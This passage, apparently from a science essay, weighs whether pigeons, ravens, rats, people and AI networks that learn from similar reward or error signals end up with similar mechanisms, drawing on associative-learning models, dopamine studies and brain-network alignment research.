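Here s is the learner's current situation, or state, and s′ is the next one. V is the future reward the learner predicts from a state, and r is the reward it receives between s and s′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. If food follows at once and nothing comes after it, V(s′) is zero and the formula reduces to r − V(s), which is Rescorla and Wagner's error for a single cue. The extra term, γV(s′), lets a state gain value from the next one even when no reward comes between them.

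Suppose a tone now comes before the light, and the light comes before food worth 1, with the learning rate still 0.3 and γ set to 1.

| Trial | Value of the light | Value of the tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.216 |

The light gains value as before. The tone gains no value on the first trial, because the light has no value yet when it appears. From the second trial on, the tone gains value from the light. With enough trials, value can spread back along a chain of any length.

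This formula resembles theories of animal learning because reinforcement learning drew on them. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the main developers of reinforcement learning, set out in the late 1970s to build an agent that could explore its surroundings like a pigeon or a rat. Crair (2025) reports in *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* that Sutton had studied psychology and was "mining the psychological literature for animals". Sutton describes the method as "basically instrumental learning", another name for operant conditioning.

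The first premise of the argument from signals to cognition is therefore partly true by design. But Sutton and Barto borrowed from a theory about animals, and the success of their programs does not show that the theory is right. The theory is also incomplete, because neither formula above includes uncertainty. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) combines the prediction of long-term reward with the idea that animals keep track of how uncertain they are about each association.

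### The associative learning paradox

The biologist Johan Lind pointed out in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) that researchers celebrate associative learning in AI for beating people at chess and Go, but often dismiss it in animals as too simple to explain flexible behaviour. He called this the associative learning paradox. He added that experimenters who do control for associative learning often consider only its simplest forms, and so may wrongly rule it out. In a 2023 comment that Crair quotes, Lind found it "increasingly ironic" that biologists still consider associative learning insufficient for biological intelligence. He does distinguish people from other animals, based on their symbolic language and cumulative culture.

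AlphaGo Zero is the sort of program Lind has in mind. Google DeepMind gave it a reward of +1 for each game of Go it won and −1 for each it lost. It started with no knowledge of strategy, and after 40 days it played better than any human.

This success has limited relevance to animals. *Social learning through associative processes*, which defends the associative view of animals, acknowledges that such systems combine associative learning with sophisticated perceptual processing and other algorithms. AlphaGo Zero, for example, looked ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move, an ability that sceptics doubt animals have. It also practised on millions of games, whereas the ravens in one experiment that Lind simulated had a few dozen training trials.

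AlphaGo Zero refutes the claim that no system could learn complex behaviour from a signal as simple as reward. But researchers would have to study animals to find out how much an animal could learn from reward without the program's other components and its enormous amount of practice.

### Pigeons and striped discs

Wasserman, Kain and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Resolving the associative learning paradox by category learning in pigeons*, gave pigeons a task designed to make verbal rules useless. The birds saw discs filled with parallel black and white lines that varied in width and tilt, so each disc can be plotted as a point on a plane, with width on one axis and tilt on the other. The experimenters drew two concentric rings on this plane, cut each ring into four sections and divided the eight sections between two categories. No simple rule about width or tilt, such as putting wide lines in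 one category and narrow lines in the other, sorts these discs.

A bird pecked one of two buttons to classify each disc and received food if it was right. After a mistake it had to repeat the trial until it chose correctly, but only first attempts counted towards its score. The discs never repeated, so memorising individual discs would not help a pigeon unless it generalised to similar ones.

All four birds started at chance, about 50 per cent correct, and eventually averaged 68 per cent. Wasserman, Turner and Güntürkün (2024) add in *The Pigeon as a Model of Complex Visual Processing and Category Learning* that accuracy was 73 per cent in the middle of the sections and 63 per cent near their boundaries. The birds clearly learned something but were far from mastering the task. Wasserman predicts that people would do badly and probably give up.

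People and pigeons do differ on easier versions of the task, where a single dimension separates the categories. People learn these much faster than versions that require combining width and tilt. But in an experiment described in *Categorization*, a review of animal studies, pigeons learned both kinds equally fast, with eight birds on each. The review attributes this to pigeons' weakness in selective attention, the ability to concentrate on one dimension and ignore the other. That weakness may do no harm, or even help, when no single dimension is enough to separate the categories.

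Turner and Wasserman (2023), in *The pigeon as a machine*, then asked whether a simple associative model could reproduce the birds' learning. They used data from 24 pigeons on four tasks, including the four birds that had learned the sectioned rings. The model covers the plane of widths and tilts with 400 points, each linked to both category responses. When a disc appears, the points near it become active, and the closest become most active. The model adds up the links of the active points and chooses each category with a probability proportional to its total. After the feedback, every link changes by

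a(f − P)K

where P is the present strength of the link, f is 1 for the rewarded category and 0 for the other, K is the activity of the point and a is the learning rate. For example, with a learning rate of 0.3, a link of zero to the rewarded category grows to 0.30 at a point with full activity and to 0.15 at a point with half. This is how the model generalises from discs it has seen to new ones.

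The model has only two adjustable parameters, the learning rate and how steeply activity falls with distance. Turner and Wasserman fitted both to each bird separately, and the model's learning curves closely followed the pigeons' average curves on all four tasks. The model also reproduced some less obvious results. For example, eight birds learned to tell two complete rings apart, exceeding 85 per cent correct in each category, and then did even better on new discs from inside the inner ring and outside the outer one. In the model, this happens because the new discs lie further from the opposite category, so fewer wrong associations spread to them.

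In a sharper test using another task, eight pigeons learned to sort discs into two categories, and the experimenters then moved the boundary between them. An animal that discovered the new rule should improve on all the discs at about the same rate. An animal that had linked regions of the plane with responses should do well immediately where the old answers were still correct, start near chance in new regions, and start well below chance where the correct answers had reversed. The pigeons showed the second pattern, whether or not a one-dimensional rule was available.

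This is good evidence against the use of simple rules in these tasks. The evidence from learning speed is weaker. Birds in the two conditions needed on average 4.25 and 4.50 sessions to learn the original categories, but with only four birds per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The quality of the fit is also harder to judge than it appears from the curves, because Turner and Wasserman give no overall measure of fit and do not compare the model with a rival. They argue that more sophisticated mechanisms are unlikely to improve on a model that already captures all the main patterns, but they also suspect that many other associative models would fit equally well.

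In Turner and Wasserman's model, each link learns from its own error, so the model lacks the sum over cues, ΣV, that explains blocking in Rescorla and Wagner's rule. There is evidence, however, that pigeons learn from an error shared across cues when they sort photographs. *Mechanisms of object recognition* describes a blocking experiment by Soto and Wasserman in which pigeons first had to give different responses to objects of the same kind, so they could succeed only by learning the details of individual pictures. The experimenters then dropped half of the trials, leaving pictures that formed true categories. Because the birds already knew the correct responses, little error remained to drive learning about what the members of a category had in common. On a shared-error account, they should therefore generalise poorly to new pictures. The review describes the experiments as direct evidence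 for learning from error.

Pigeons may also have more sophisticated abilities. Wasserman's own laboratory has published work on how pigeons focus and shift attention while learning categories. The University of Iowa Comparative Cognition Lab says on its *cognitive flexibility* page that it is "yet to be established" whether such success requires higher-level brain structures or results from more basic associative mechanisms.

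Comparing pigeons with people also shows how little we may be able to infer from a shared signal. In *The Lords of the Rings*, O'Donoghue, Broschard and colleagues gave people and pigeons the task with two complete rings. Their behaviour was broadly similar, but the people seemed to test and reject one-dimensional rules at first, while the pigeons seemed to rely on association throughout. According to Crair, most of the students eventually succeeded after they stopped looking for rules, and they could not easily explain what they had learned. People and pigeons may have ended up with similar mechanisms, but they seem to have learned in different ways.

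### Apes and ravens that save tools

Sorting discs requires one response to what is on the screen, but planning seems to require more, because the animal must act now for something not yet present. Lind simulated two well-known planning experiments to test whether associative learning could produce the same behaviour.

In the first, Mulcahy and Call (2006) taught orangutans and bonobos to use a tube or a hook to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from the useful tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave the room and returned after an hour, or after 14 hours in one experiment. If it had taken the useful tool, it could then use it to get the reward. An ape choosing at random would pick the useful tool 25 per cent of the time.

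Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) gave ravens a similar problem. The birds learned to drop a stone into an apparatus and to hand a bottle cap to a person in exchange for food. They could also learn that the other objects were useless. In the tests, they chose an object and usually had to wait 15 minutes, or 17 hours in one experiment, before they could use it. In some tests, the choices also included a small, immediate food reward, which a raven had to pass up to get the larger reward later.

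Lind used a model from Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*. It stores two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of performing an action towards a stimulus, and the other, w, is the value of the stimulus itself. After each step they change by

Δv = α(u + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u + w′ − w)

where α is the learning rate, u is the inborn value of whatever comes next (high for food, zero for a bottle cap) and w′ is its learned value. The second line is the temporal-difference error with γ equal to 1.

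The model's central mechanism is conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because it leads to a reward. For instance, a rabbit that has often heard a click before food will learn to do things that produce only the click. Similarly, when the raven gives a bottle cap to a person and receives food, both giving the cap and the sight of the person gain value. On later trials, picking up the cap leads to the sight of the person, so picking it up gains value too, even though no food follows immediately. The cap itself also becomes valuable. When the raven later finds the cap among useless objects, it tends to take the cap because that action has the highest value. When the person appears after the delay, the raven hands over the cap, as it has learned to do.

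At no point does the model imagine the exchange. It only compares the values of the actions available now.

The apparent self-control has the same explanation. The model chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of that action's value. Lind set the value of the large reward to 6 and that of the small one to 2. If the simulated raven learned to value taking the cap at the full 6, it would be *e*⁴, or about 55, times as likely to take the cap as the small reward, without having to resist temptation.

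Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each procedure, using the same learning settings for apes and ravens. The simulated animals chose the useful objects well above chance. The simulated apes improved over the first two experiments and did worse when the hook replaced the tube, as the real apes had. The simulated ravens did worse when the small reward appeared and were almost perfect in the final test, which had no delay. The model also reproduced the ravens' higher overall success. Since the settings were the same, this difference came from the training, which was more extensive for the ravens and included experience with the useless objects. Someone comparing only the scores might have concluded that ravens plan better than apes.

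The match was not exact. The simulated ravens did worse than the real ones with the stone, perhaps because the real birds had grown up among people and knew many objects and experimental set-ups. The real birds' performance with the bottle cap also fell more than the simulated birds' when the small reward appeared. The worst match was in the last ape experiment, in which two new apes received a reward for bringing back the tool without having to use it. They brought it back only 2 times in 16, less often than the model did.

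Lind also removed the stimulus values and kept only the first equation, which is Rescorla and Wagner's rule applied to actions. This version could not learn to take an object that brought no immediate reward, and it increasingly chose the small reward. Experimenters who rule out only this kind of associative learning have therefore not ruled out the kind in Lind's full model.

Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in domains for which it has no inborn predisposition. The model's behaviour satisfies this definition, so anyone who thinks planning must involve imagining the future needs a stricter definition and an experiment that tests for it.

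### What a good fit can establish

Lind concludes that we cannot rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of both experiments. This conclusion is justified, but it is weaker than the claim that the apes and ravens did not plan. A raven that imagined the later exchange would also choose the bottle cap, so by the odds formula the behaviour hardly favours either hypothesis.

An experiment would be more informative if the two hypotheses predicted different results. Lind recommends testing animals without rewards, as psychologists do in outcome-revaluation studies. For example, an experimenter could train a raven with the bottle cap, separately make the food unattractive, and then offer the cap again. In Lind's model, the cap would keep its old value until new trials reduced it. A raven that thought ahead to the food might refuse the cap at once. Refusal would not rule out associative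 learning, however, since a richer associative model could link the cap directly to the food. Lind's model also doesn't yet cover food-storing species such as scrub jays, whose behaviour probably depends on inherited specialisations.

Heyes defends associative learning with a similar qualification. She argues that it deserves consideration as an explanation for intelligent behaviour in any animal, because it is widespread and contributes to complex human behaviour too. But she does not think it should be preferred by default when a more sophisticated explanation fits equally well, so she rejects the usual appeal to Morgan's canon.

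Heyes's main example is an experiment by Horner and colleagues in which six female chimpanzees chose between tokens of two colours. One colour brought food only to the chooser, and the other also brought food to a partner in the next enclosure. The chimpanzees chose the shared reward more often when a partner was present, and the experimenters concluded that the animals were sensitive to others' needs. Heyes noticed that the food was banana wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. A chimpanzee who had often heard rustling just before eating might have come to like the sound, and the shared reward produced twice as much of it.

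This explanation also fits the control trials, in which there was no partner to unwrap a second piece and the preference disappeared. Heyes doesn't claim that it is correct, but asks researchers to work out both explanations in enough detail that they predict different results. Here, an experimenter could give the partner unwrapped banana. The preference should then disappear if it depends on the rustling, but remain if it depends on concern for the partner.

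Johnston, Brecht and Nieder (2023), in *Crows flexibly apply statistical inferences based on previous experience*, taught crows that different stimuli brought food with different probabilities. The crows preferred the stimulus with the higher probability, even when the experimenters equalised the number of rewards. Johnston and colleagues took this as a sign of true statistical inference. But George, Dwyer and colleagues (2024), in *Apparent statistical inference in crows may reflect simple reinforcement learning*, reproduced the main results with a model that has no explicit representation of probability.

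Rescorla and Wagner's rule shows how the crow could choose the more reliable stimulus without calculating frequencies. Suppose food worth 1 follows a stimulus with probability p. The average change in the stimulus's learned value, V, is then k(p − V), which is zero when V equals p. V rises after food and falls when no food comes, until it hovers around p. Equalising the number of rewards doesn't change where it settles. A value that tracks a probability might itself count as a representation of that probability, in which case the crow's ability would be real but much simpler than the term "statistical inference" usually suggests. George and colleagues also found that their model accounted for the data better than the original explanation did, which is stronger evidence than a good fit without a competing model.

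None of these studies directly compared an animal with an AI system, although some public claims suggest otherwise. In the University of Iowa's *Using associative learning, in some ways a pigeon's peck can mirror high tech* (2023), Wasserman says that AI uses "the same system or an equivalent system" to the pigeon's. The evidence supports the narrower claim that an error-correcting rule, like those in machine learning, can reproduce how pigeons learn certain categories. Crair goes further and argues that language models trained with reinforcement learning need no reasoning, because the method requires only trying actions and remembering which brought reward. But this describes only the training procedure, which leaves open what mechanism the model learns.

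The disc experiments provide especially little information about representation. Turner and Wasserman gave their model the width and tilt of the lines as two numbers, whereas a pigeon has to extract them from an image, if it represents them separately at all. A deep network trained on the same images would also have to form its own representations. Wasserman's group uses a different model for photographs, in which pictures of the same kind share certain elements. So even the theory of the pigeon has no single account of what the bird represents.

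Brain recordings could help test whether pigeons and AI systems also represent categories in similar ways. Wasserman and colleagues mention that, in one visual area of the pigeon's forebrain, the category "human" could be identified from the combined activity of 33 neurons, but not from any single neuron. Researchers could train a network on the same photographs and check whether its internal units group them as the pigeon's neurons do and confuse the same ones.

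## Whether brains and artificial networks learn from the same signals

The argument's first premise is that two systems learned from similar signals. A network's learning signal is easy to identify because engineers wrote the training program and know what it computes. With an animal or a person, an experimenter controls only the external signal, such as grain or the word "right". The brain may convert this signal into another quantity before any connections between neurons change, and researchers have to record from the brain to identify that quantity.

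### Dopamine as a prediction error

The best-known candidate is dopamine, a chemical messenger released by certain midbrain neurons. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that the firing of these neurons represents the temporal-difference error of reinforcement learning, r + γV(s′) − V(s). The proposal built on more than a decade of recordings, as Dudhabhate and Costa recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026). In the experiments on macaque monkeys, the firing of between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons fitted the proposal.

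Suppose γ is 1 and a monkey has learned that a light always comes before a reward worth 1. The formula then gives an error for each event, which we can compare with the firing.

| Event | Error | What most of the neurons did |
|---|---|---|
| A reward arrives without warning | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Fired more |
| The light comes on | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Fired more |
| The reward follows the light, as expected | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Did not change |
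| The expected reward fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Fired less |

A neuron that simply responded to reward would ignore the light and fire when the expected reward came. These neurons did the opposite.

Other laboratories have since found the same pattern in other species, using different tasks and ways of measuring dopamine. When Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons during a test of Kamin's blocking effect, the rats learned about the cue that is normally blocked. Inhibiting the neurons had the same effect as a disappointing outcome. Dopamine can therefore drive learning as an error would, although activating the neurons artificially cannot show what their natural firing conveys.

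Natural dopamine firing is more varied than the 1997 proposal suggests. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and the error-like pattern is clearest in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens. Even there, some results don't fit. Dopamine neurons can respond when an experimenter swaps one reward for another of similar size, although the value hasn't changed and the formula gives no error. Dopamine also contributes to learning that involves no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that the signals mostly match the simple model in tasks it can solve, and depart from it when animals do something more complex. The many successful replications on simple tasks therefore support the model less than their number suggests.

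### Looking back from the reward

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues made the more radical proposal that animals learn by looking back from a reward to whatever came before it. A temporal-difference learner looks forward, so it predicts what will follow a tone. The two directions can give different answers. If a tone sounds 100 times and food comes only after 50 of those tones, then food follows the tone only half the time, but a tone came before every meal. In their model, ANCCR, dopamine conveys that a cue is a likely cause of the reward. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that this signal is not a prediction error.

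Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), including Jeong, recently tested this view in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone, with 60 seconds between trials for one group and 600 seconds for the other. The mice with short waits took 94 trials on average to start licking at the tone, while those with long waits took 8.8. Both groups therefore learned in about the same total time, even though the second group had about a tenth as many trials. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials with short waits and 3.6 with long ones. Waits of 30 and 300 seconds also produced a tenfold difference, and in a version with shocks, tripling the wait cut the number of trials needed to a third.

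In temporal-difference models, the modeller chooses the learning rate. They could reproduce the result by choosing a rate ten times higher for the long waits, but the theory gives no reason to. In the retrospective model, the animal learns when a reward arrives, and it learns more the longer it has been since the last one, so the tenfold difference follows from the theory. This is an advantage of the retrospective model, but the learning rate is part of the rule, not the signal, and two learners can use the same signal at different speeds. The mouse results are therefore stronger evidence against a fixed learning rate than against an error signal.

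There is a similar dispute about dopamine ramps. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though there should then be no prediction error. Defenders of the standard account replied that there would be an error if value rose increasingly fast near the goal, because each step would then bring a small positive surprise. According to *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, whether ramps appear depends on the time between trials, not on the delay between cue and reward. The standard account could explain this if the discount factor γ changed with the time between trials, but it is unclear why γ should.

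*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* provides evidence for the other side. It describes experiments that stimulated neurons in the nucleus accumbens and measured how the dopamine neurons responded. During long stimulation, dopamine settled below its normal level, and stronger stimulation pushed it lower, as the formula implies. If V stays constant and no reward comes, the error is γV − V, so with γ at 0.9 it is −0.1 when V is 1 and −0.2 when V is 2. If the circuit had responded only to change, dopamine would have returned to its normal level. The experiments show that the circuit can compute a temporal-difference error, but they do not explain the behavioural results that Jeong's group accounts for.

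Qian and colleagues ran an experiment to decide between the two accounts. They taught animals that a cue predicted reward, then added extra rewards, which made the cue less informative. The animals' response weakened more when the extra rewards came unannounced than when a second cue announced them. An animal that looks back from each reward should find the original cue missing before the extra rewards in both cases, so Qian and colleagues favoured the forward-looking account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as the same kind of cue. If so, every announced reward still followed a cue of that kind, and the association survived. An experiment with two cues that animals are known to distinguish would help settle this.

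Dudhabhate and Costa conclude that the field is probably about to either improve the temporal-difference account substantially or abandon it. Several of the alternatives keep the idea of a prediction error but extend it to features of the outcome other than its value. If one of these is right, a pigeon and a Go program learn from different kinds of error. If Jeong and colleagues are right, the similarity in this pathway is even weaker. The first premise is therefore fairly safe if it means only that both learn from the difference between expectation and outcome, but the more precise version that made the comparison attractive in 1997 is uncertain.

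### Looking for backpropagation in the brain

In the standard account, the dopamine error is a single number, whereas backpropagation gives each weight in a network its own correction, known as a gradient. Standard backpropagation requires the backward connections to mirror the forward ones exactly, and the cortex is not wired that way. Theorists have designed versions without this requirement, in which neural activity carries error information down through the brain. If the brain uses one of these, recordings might detect it.

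In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026), Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues looked for such activity with an encoding analysis, the most common way to compare a network with a brain. An experimenter shows a person many images and records the response at one place in the brain. The same images go through a network, and the activity of one layer is recorded as a list of numbers for each image. A statistical program then finds the weighted sum of these numbers that best predicts the brain's response to four fifths of the images, with a penalty on large weights so that it doesn't fit noise. The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses on the remaining fifth.

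Raugel and colleagues ran this analysis once with each layer's forward activity and once with the gradients that the same images produced. They located brain responses using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, from eight people who had each seen 10,000 scenes. They timed the responses using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures neurons' magnetic fields, from four people who had seen 22,500 images. Their main network was DINOv3, which learns from unlabeled images by matching the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. They repeated the comparison on eight vision models, including DINOv3, with different architectures and training objectives.

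If the brain used something like backpropagation, an artificial network's gradients should predict brain activity, and they should predict later activity than the network's forward activity does. The forward activity should match the brain's visual areas in order from first to last, and the gradients should then match them in reverse order.

The gradients of all eight models predicted brain activity. They also improved on predictions from forward activity alone, mainly in the later visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. But the gradients of successive layers did not match brain regions in the expected order. Visual information enters the cortex at an area called V1 and spreads from there. For each well-predicted region, Raugel and colleagues found the layer of DINOv3 that predicted it best, then correlated that layer's depth with the region's distance from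 V1. For forward activity the correlation was 0.35, so regions further from V1 tended to match deeper layers. The correlation for gradients should also have been positive, because the correction for a layer has to reach the region that does the same processing as that layer, but it was −0.27.

The timing also gave no sign of an error travelling back from deep layers to shallow ones. The forward activity of shallow layers matched the MEG recordings earlier than that of deep layers, but the gradients of all layers matched best at the same moment, which was also when the last layer's forward activity matched best. Raugel and colleagues conclude that deep networks and the brain may represent similar content but probably learn it in fundamentally different ways.

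I would put more weight on the absence of the expected order than on the apparent reversal.

 

The correlation of −0.27 is modest and barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither fMRI nor MEG can resolve individual layers of the cortex, let alone single synapses, so both could miss a fine-grained error signal. Gradients also depend on which error the network minimises. Nobody knows what error the brain minimises, if any, so the mismatch could come from a different objective or from a different way of delivering corrections.

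The gradients' success in predicting brain responses is also ambiguous, because a gradient computed from an image carries information about that image and may predict the brain's response for that reason alone. Still, the study shows the risk of inferring similar learning from forward activity alone. The network's forward activity matched the visual hierarchy in the usual way, and anyone who had looked only at that might have concluded that the network and the brain learned alike.

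### People who got feedback and models that did not

Raugel and colleagues compared networks with brains that had already finished most of their visual learning. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied people while they were learning. They taught 102 adults Brocanto2, an artificial language with 13 words for describing pieces and moves in a board game. Without being told the rules, the learners heard a phrase, judged whether it was grammatical, and then saw a tick or a cross as feedback. They trained for seven days, with the first session in an fMRI scanner, and then judged 144 new items without feedback.

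Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the same language. All had the same two-layer architecture. One learned to predict the next token, another learned from corrective labels to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, a third did both, and a fourth learned the classification from reward.

The study compared these models with each other and with the brain using representational similarity analysis. For every pair of sentences, this method measures how differently a system responds to the two, producing a table of differences. The tables of two systems can then be correlated without fitting any weights, even if one system consists of neurons and the other of artificial units.

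The prediction and feedback models were very different inside. The correlation between their tables was 0.081 in the first hidden layer and 0.076 in the second. When Yang and colleagues retrained the same kind of model from new random weights, the correlations averaged between 0.71 and 0.78, so chance differences between training runs cannot explain the gap.

The learning signal may not fully explain the result either. The prediction model was trained only on grammatical sentences, because it had to learn to produce them, while the feedback model was trained on ungrammatical ones as well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the learning signal from the rest of the training experience. They trained another prediction model on twice as many sentences, to equal the number of items in the human task, and it matched the brain in the same way, but those sentences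 were all grammatical too.

Although the people had learned from feedback, the prediction model best matched the brain patterns they shared. It explained the largest share of differences between brain responses on its own, beyond what the other models explained, and was the best match in 8 of 12 brain networks. The feedback model's match was weaker and much less stable. Maps of where it matched the brain correlated at 0.11 to 0.13 between training runs, compared with about 0.86 for the prediction model. The reward model judged sentences with about 96 per cent accuracy but showed no reliable match with the brain.

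The feedback model better explained why some people learned more than others. Yang and colleagues built a model of each learner and used it to predict that person's score on the final test. With early answers alone, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.27. Adding the brain activity associated with the feedback model raised this to 0.43, while adding the activity associated with the prediction model did not significantly improve it. This result calls for caution because the difference between the two kinds of brain activity was only just significant (p = 0.047) and the feedback model's maps were unstable.

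These results complicate the first premise. The experimenters gave people feedback as ticks and crosses, but people also heard strings of words and could form expectations about the next word without anyone marking those expectations right or wrong. Someone who knew only the training set-up would have picked the feedback model as the closest counterpart. The prediction model's better match does not show that people learned by predicting, since a brain could form similar representations in another way. Yang and colleagues say that their results do not establish prediction as either necessary or sufficient for human learning.

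### What an untrained network can match

An alignment score is hard to interpret without knowing how well an untrained network would do. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) compared an untrained network with networks trained by four learning rules. The rules were backpropagation; feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections; predictive coding, in which each layer reduces its own prediction errors; and spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which changes a connection according to which of the two neurons it joins fires first. All the networks had the same architecture, and Leutenegger compared their responses to 720 photographs with fMRI recordings from three people.

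| Network | Similarity to V1 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.053 |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 0.027 |
| Backpropagation | 0.022 |
| Predictive coding | 0.012 |
| Feedback alignment | 0.009 |

The network trained by backpropagation classified 75 per cent of test images correctly, while the untrained network classified 10 per cent correctly, which is chance level with ten categories. Yet the untrained network resembled V1 more closely than any of the other networks did.

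Later work has largely withdrawn this ranking. The networks had trained on images 32 pixels wide, but the comparison with the brain used images 224 pixels wide. A companion study, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), found that this mismatch could create or substantially change the untrained network's advantage. At 32 pixels, the untrained network and the one trained by backpropagation scored about the same. A single brightness value per image matched V1 as well as the untrained network did.

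*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) then traced the untrained network's advantage to a choice in the data analysis. Images with strong contrast produce strong responses throughout V1. Unless the analyst first subtracts the average response pattern, this overall strength dominates the table of differences, even more so for the untrained network than for the trained one. Subtracting the average pattern reduced the advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. Across 28 ways of analysing the same data, the untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 and the trained one in 9, with no clear difference in 14. The trained network was also ahead in an encoding analysis, both in these data and in a second set from eight people. But a simple description of each image's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than every network.

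So untrained networks do not reliably beat trained ones in similarity to V1, as the first paper's title suggests, but they can match or beat them under commonly used analyses. Even a small software fault can change the outcome. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), Leutenegger reported that predictive coding preserved similarity to V1 better than backpropagation did. A correction then explained that the program had processed some networks differently at testing, and that fixing this reversed the result.

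Untrained networks also do well in a more active task. Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues (2026), in *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame*, recorded about 15 hours of fMRI from each of five people playing Super Mario Bros. and trained networks with the same basic architecture on different signals from the game. One network was rewarded for moving right and scoring points, others learned to imitate a player's button presses, and another learned to predict the features that an existing image-recognition network extracted from each frame.

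The network that learned from reward predicted brain activity best, followed by the imitation networks, the vision network and an untrained one. But the differences amounted to less than 1 per cent of the variation in brain activity. The networks also predicted activity in the same regions, and their maps correlated at 0.97 on average. Paugam and colleagues suspect the results were similar partly because the game reuses the same few images. A jump always produces much the same pixels, so even random connections preserve enough information for the fitted weights to detect it. All the networks did much worse on game levels they had not trained on. eLife's editors considered the evidence on this point incomplete, because the fitted weights, rather than the networks, may have failed to generalise.

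Such results weaken alignment scores as evidence of shared learning. An untrained network has learned from no signal, so if it scores about as well as a trained one, the fraction in the odds formula is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. The match must then come from something else, such as the network's architecture, information in the images or the weights that the researchers fitted. It is more informative to measure how much training improves the score, and whether one signal improves it more than another.

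Some of the evidence holds up by that measure. Yang and colleagues removed whatever an untrained transformer could explain before comparing their models with the brain, so the prediction model's advantage does not come from its architecture alone. In Raugel and colleagues' study, DINOv3's scores rose during training. Leutenegger found that backpropagation scored higher than no training in a later visual area that responds to objects, in all 36 combinations of analysis settings. The difference was tiny, though, and six larger networks did not show it consistently.

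### Watching learning as it happens

Most of these comparisons are made after a network has been trained. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, showed why the course of learning can be more informative. They trained simple networks to link eight items, such as an oak or a pine, with their properties, and varied the learning rule continuously. A wide range of rules brought the error to zero, so it was impossible to tell those rules apart by final performance.

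Children learning about the natural world tend to grasp broad distinctions, such as that between animals and plants, before finer ones. They also learn in stages and make odd mistakes along the way, such as believing that worms have bones. Artificial networks trained with backpropagation reproduced all three patterns, as did networks trained with several related rules. Networks whose rules relied heavily on strengthening connections between units that are active together did not reproduce all three. These patterns therefore rule out some candidate learning rules, but they don't distinguish backpropagation from the related rules.

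The networks' internal representations also changed in different ways under different rules, and neuroscientists could look for those changes in the brain. To do so, they would need recordings from the same people throughout learning. Yang and colleagues scanned their learners only on the first of the seven days, so they had to compare every stage of their models' training with that one session.

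## How the same learning signal can produce different mechanisms

Whatever signal the brain turns out to use, inferring similar cognition also requires that similar signals tend to produce similar mechanisms and that the learners' other differences do not matter for the capacity in question. Researchers can test both premises by keeping the signal the same, varying something else, and checking what the learners acquire. Psychologists have done this with rats since the early 1980s, and machine-learning researchers now do it with networks whose internal activity they can read and alter.

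### When pressing a lever becomes a habit

A rat that presses a lever for food may have learned that pressing brings food, and press because it wants the food. Psychologists call this a goal-directed action. Or the rat may have learned only a link between the lever and the movement, as Thorndike believed his cats did, in which case the pressing is a habit. The two kinds of pressing look the same as long as the rat likes the food.

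Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated them with outcome devaluation, which makes the food unattractive after training. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual design. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets, with either moderate or extensive training. Experimenters then devalue the pellets for half the rats, either by letting them eat their fill or by making them ill after eating. The other rats go through the same procedure with a different food. In the final test, the rats can press the lever again, but it no longer delivers food.

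If pressing still produced pellets, a rat could taste one and learn from it that pressing was no longer worthwhile. When no pellets come, the rat can press less only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. A habit includes no information about the pellets, so a rat acting from habit should keep pressing.

Adams reported in 1982 that heavily trained rats kept pressing a lever for food after the food had been devalued, while rats with less training pressed less. All of them had learned from the same food for the same action, and they behaved alike before the devaluation. Lind's simulated ravens would act like the heavily trained rats and keep choosing a bottle cap after the food they exchanged it for had been devalued.

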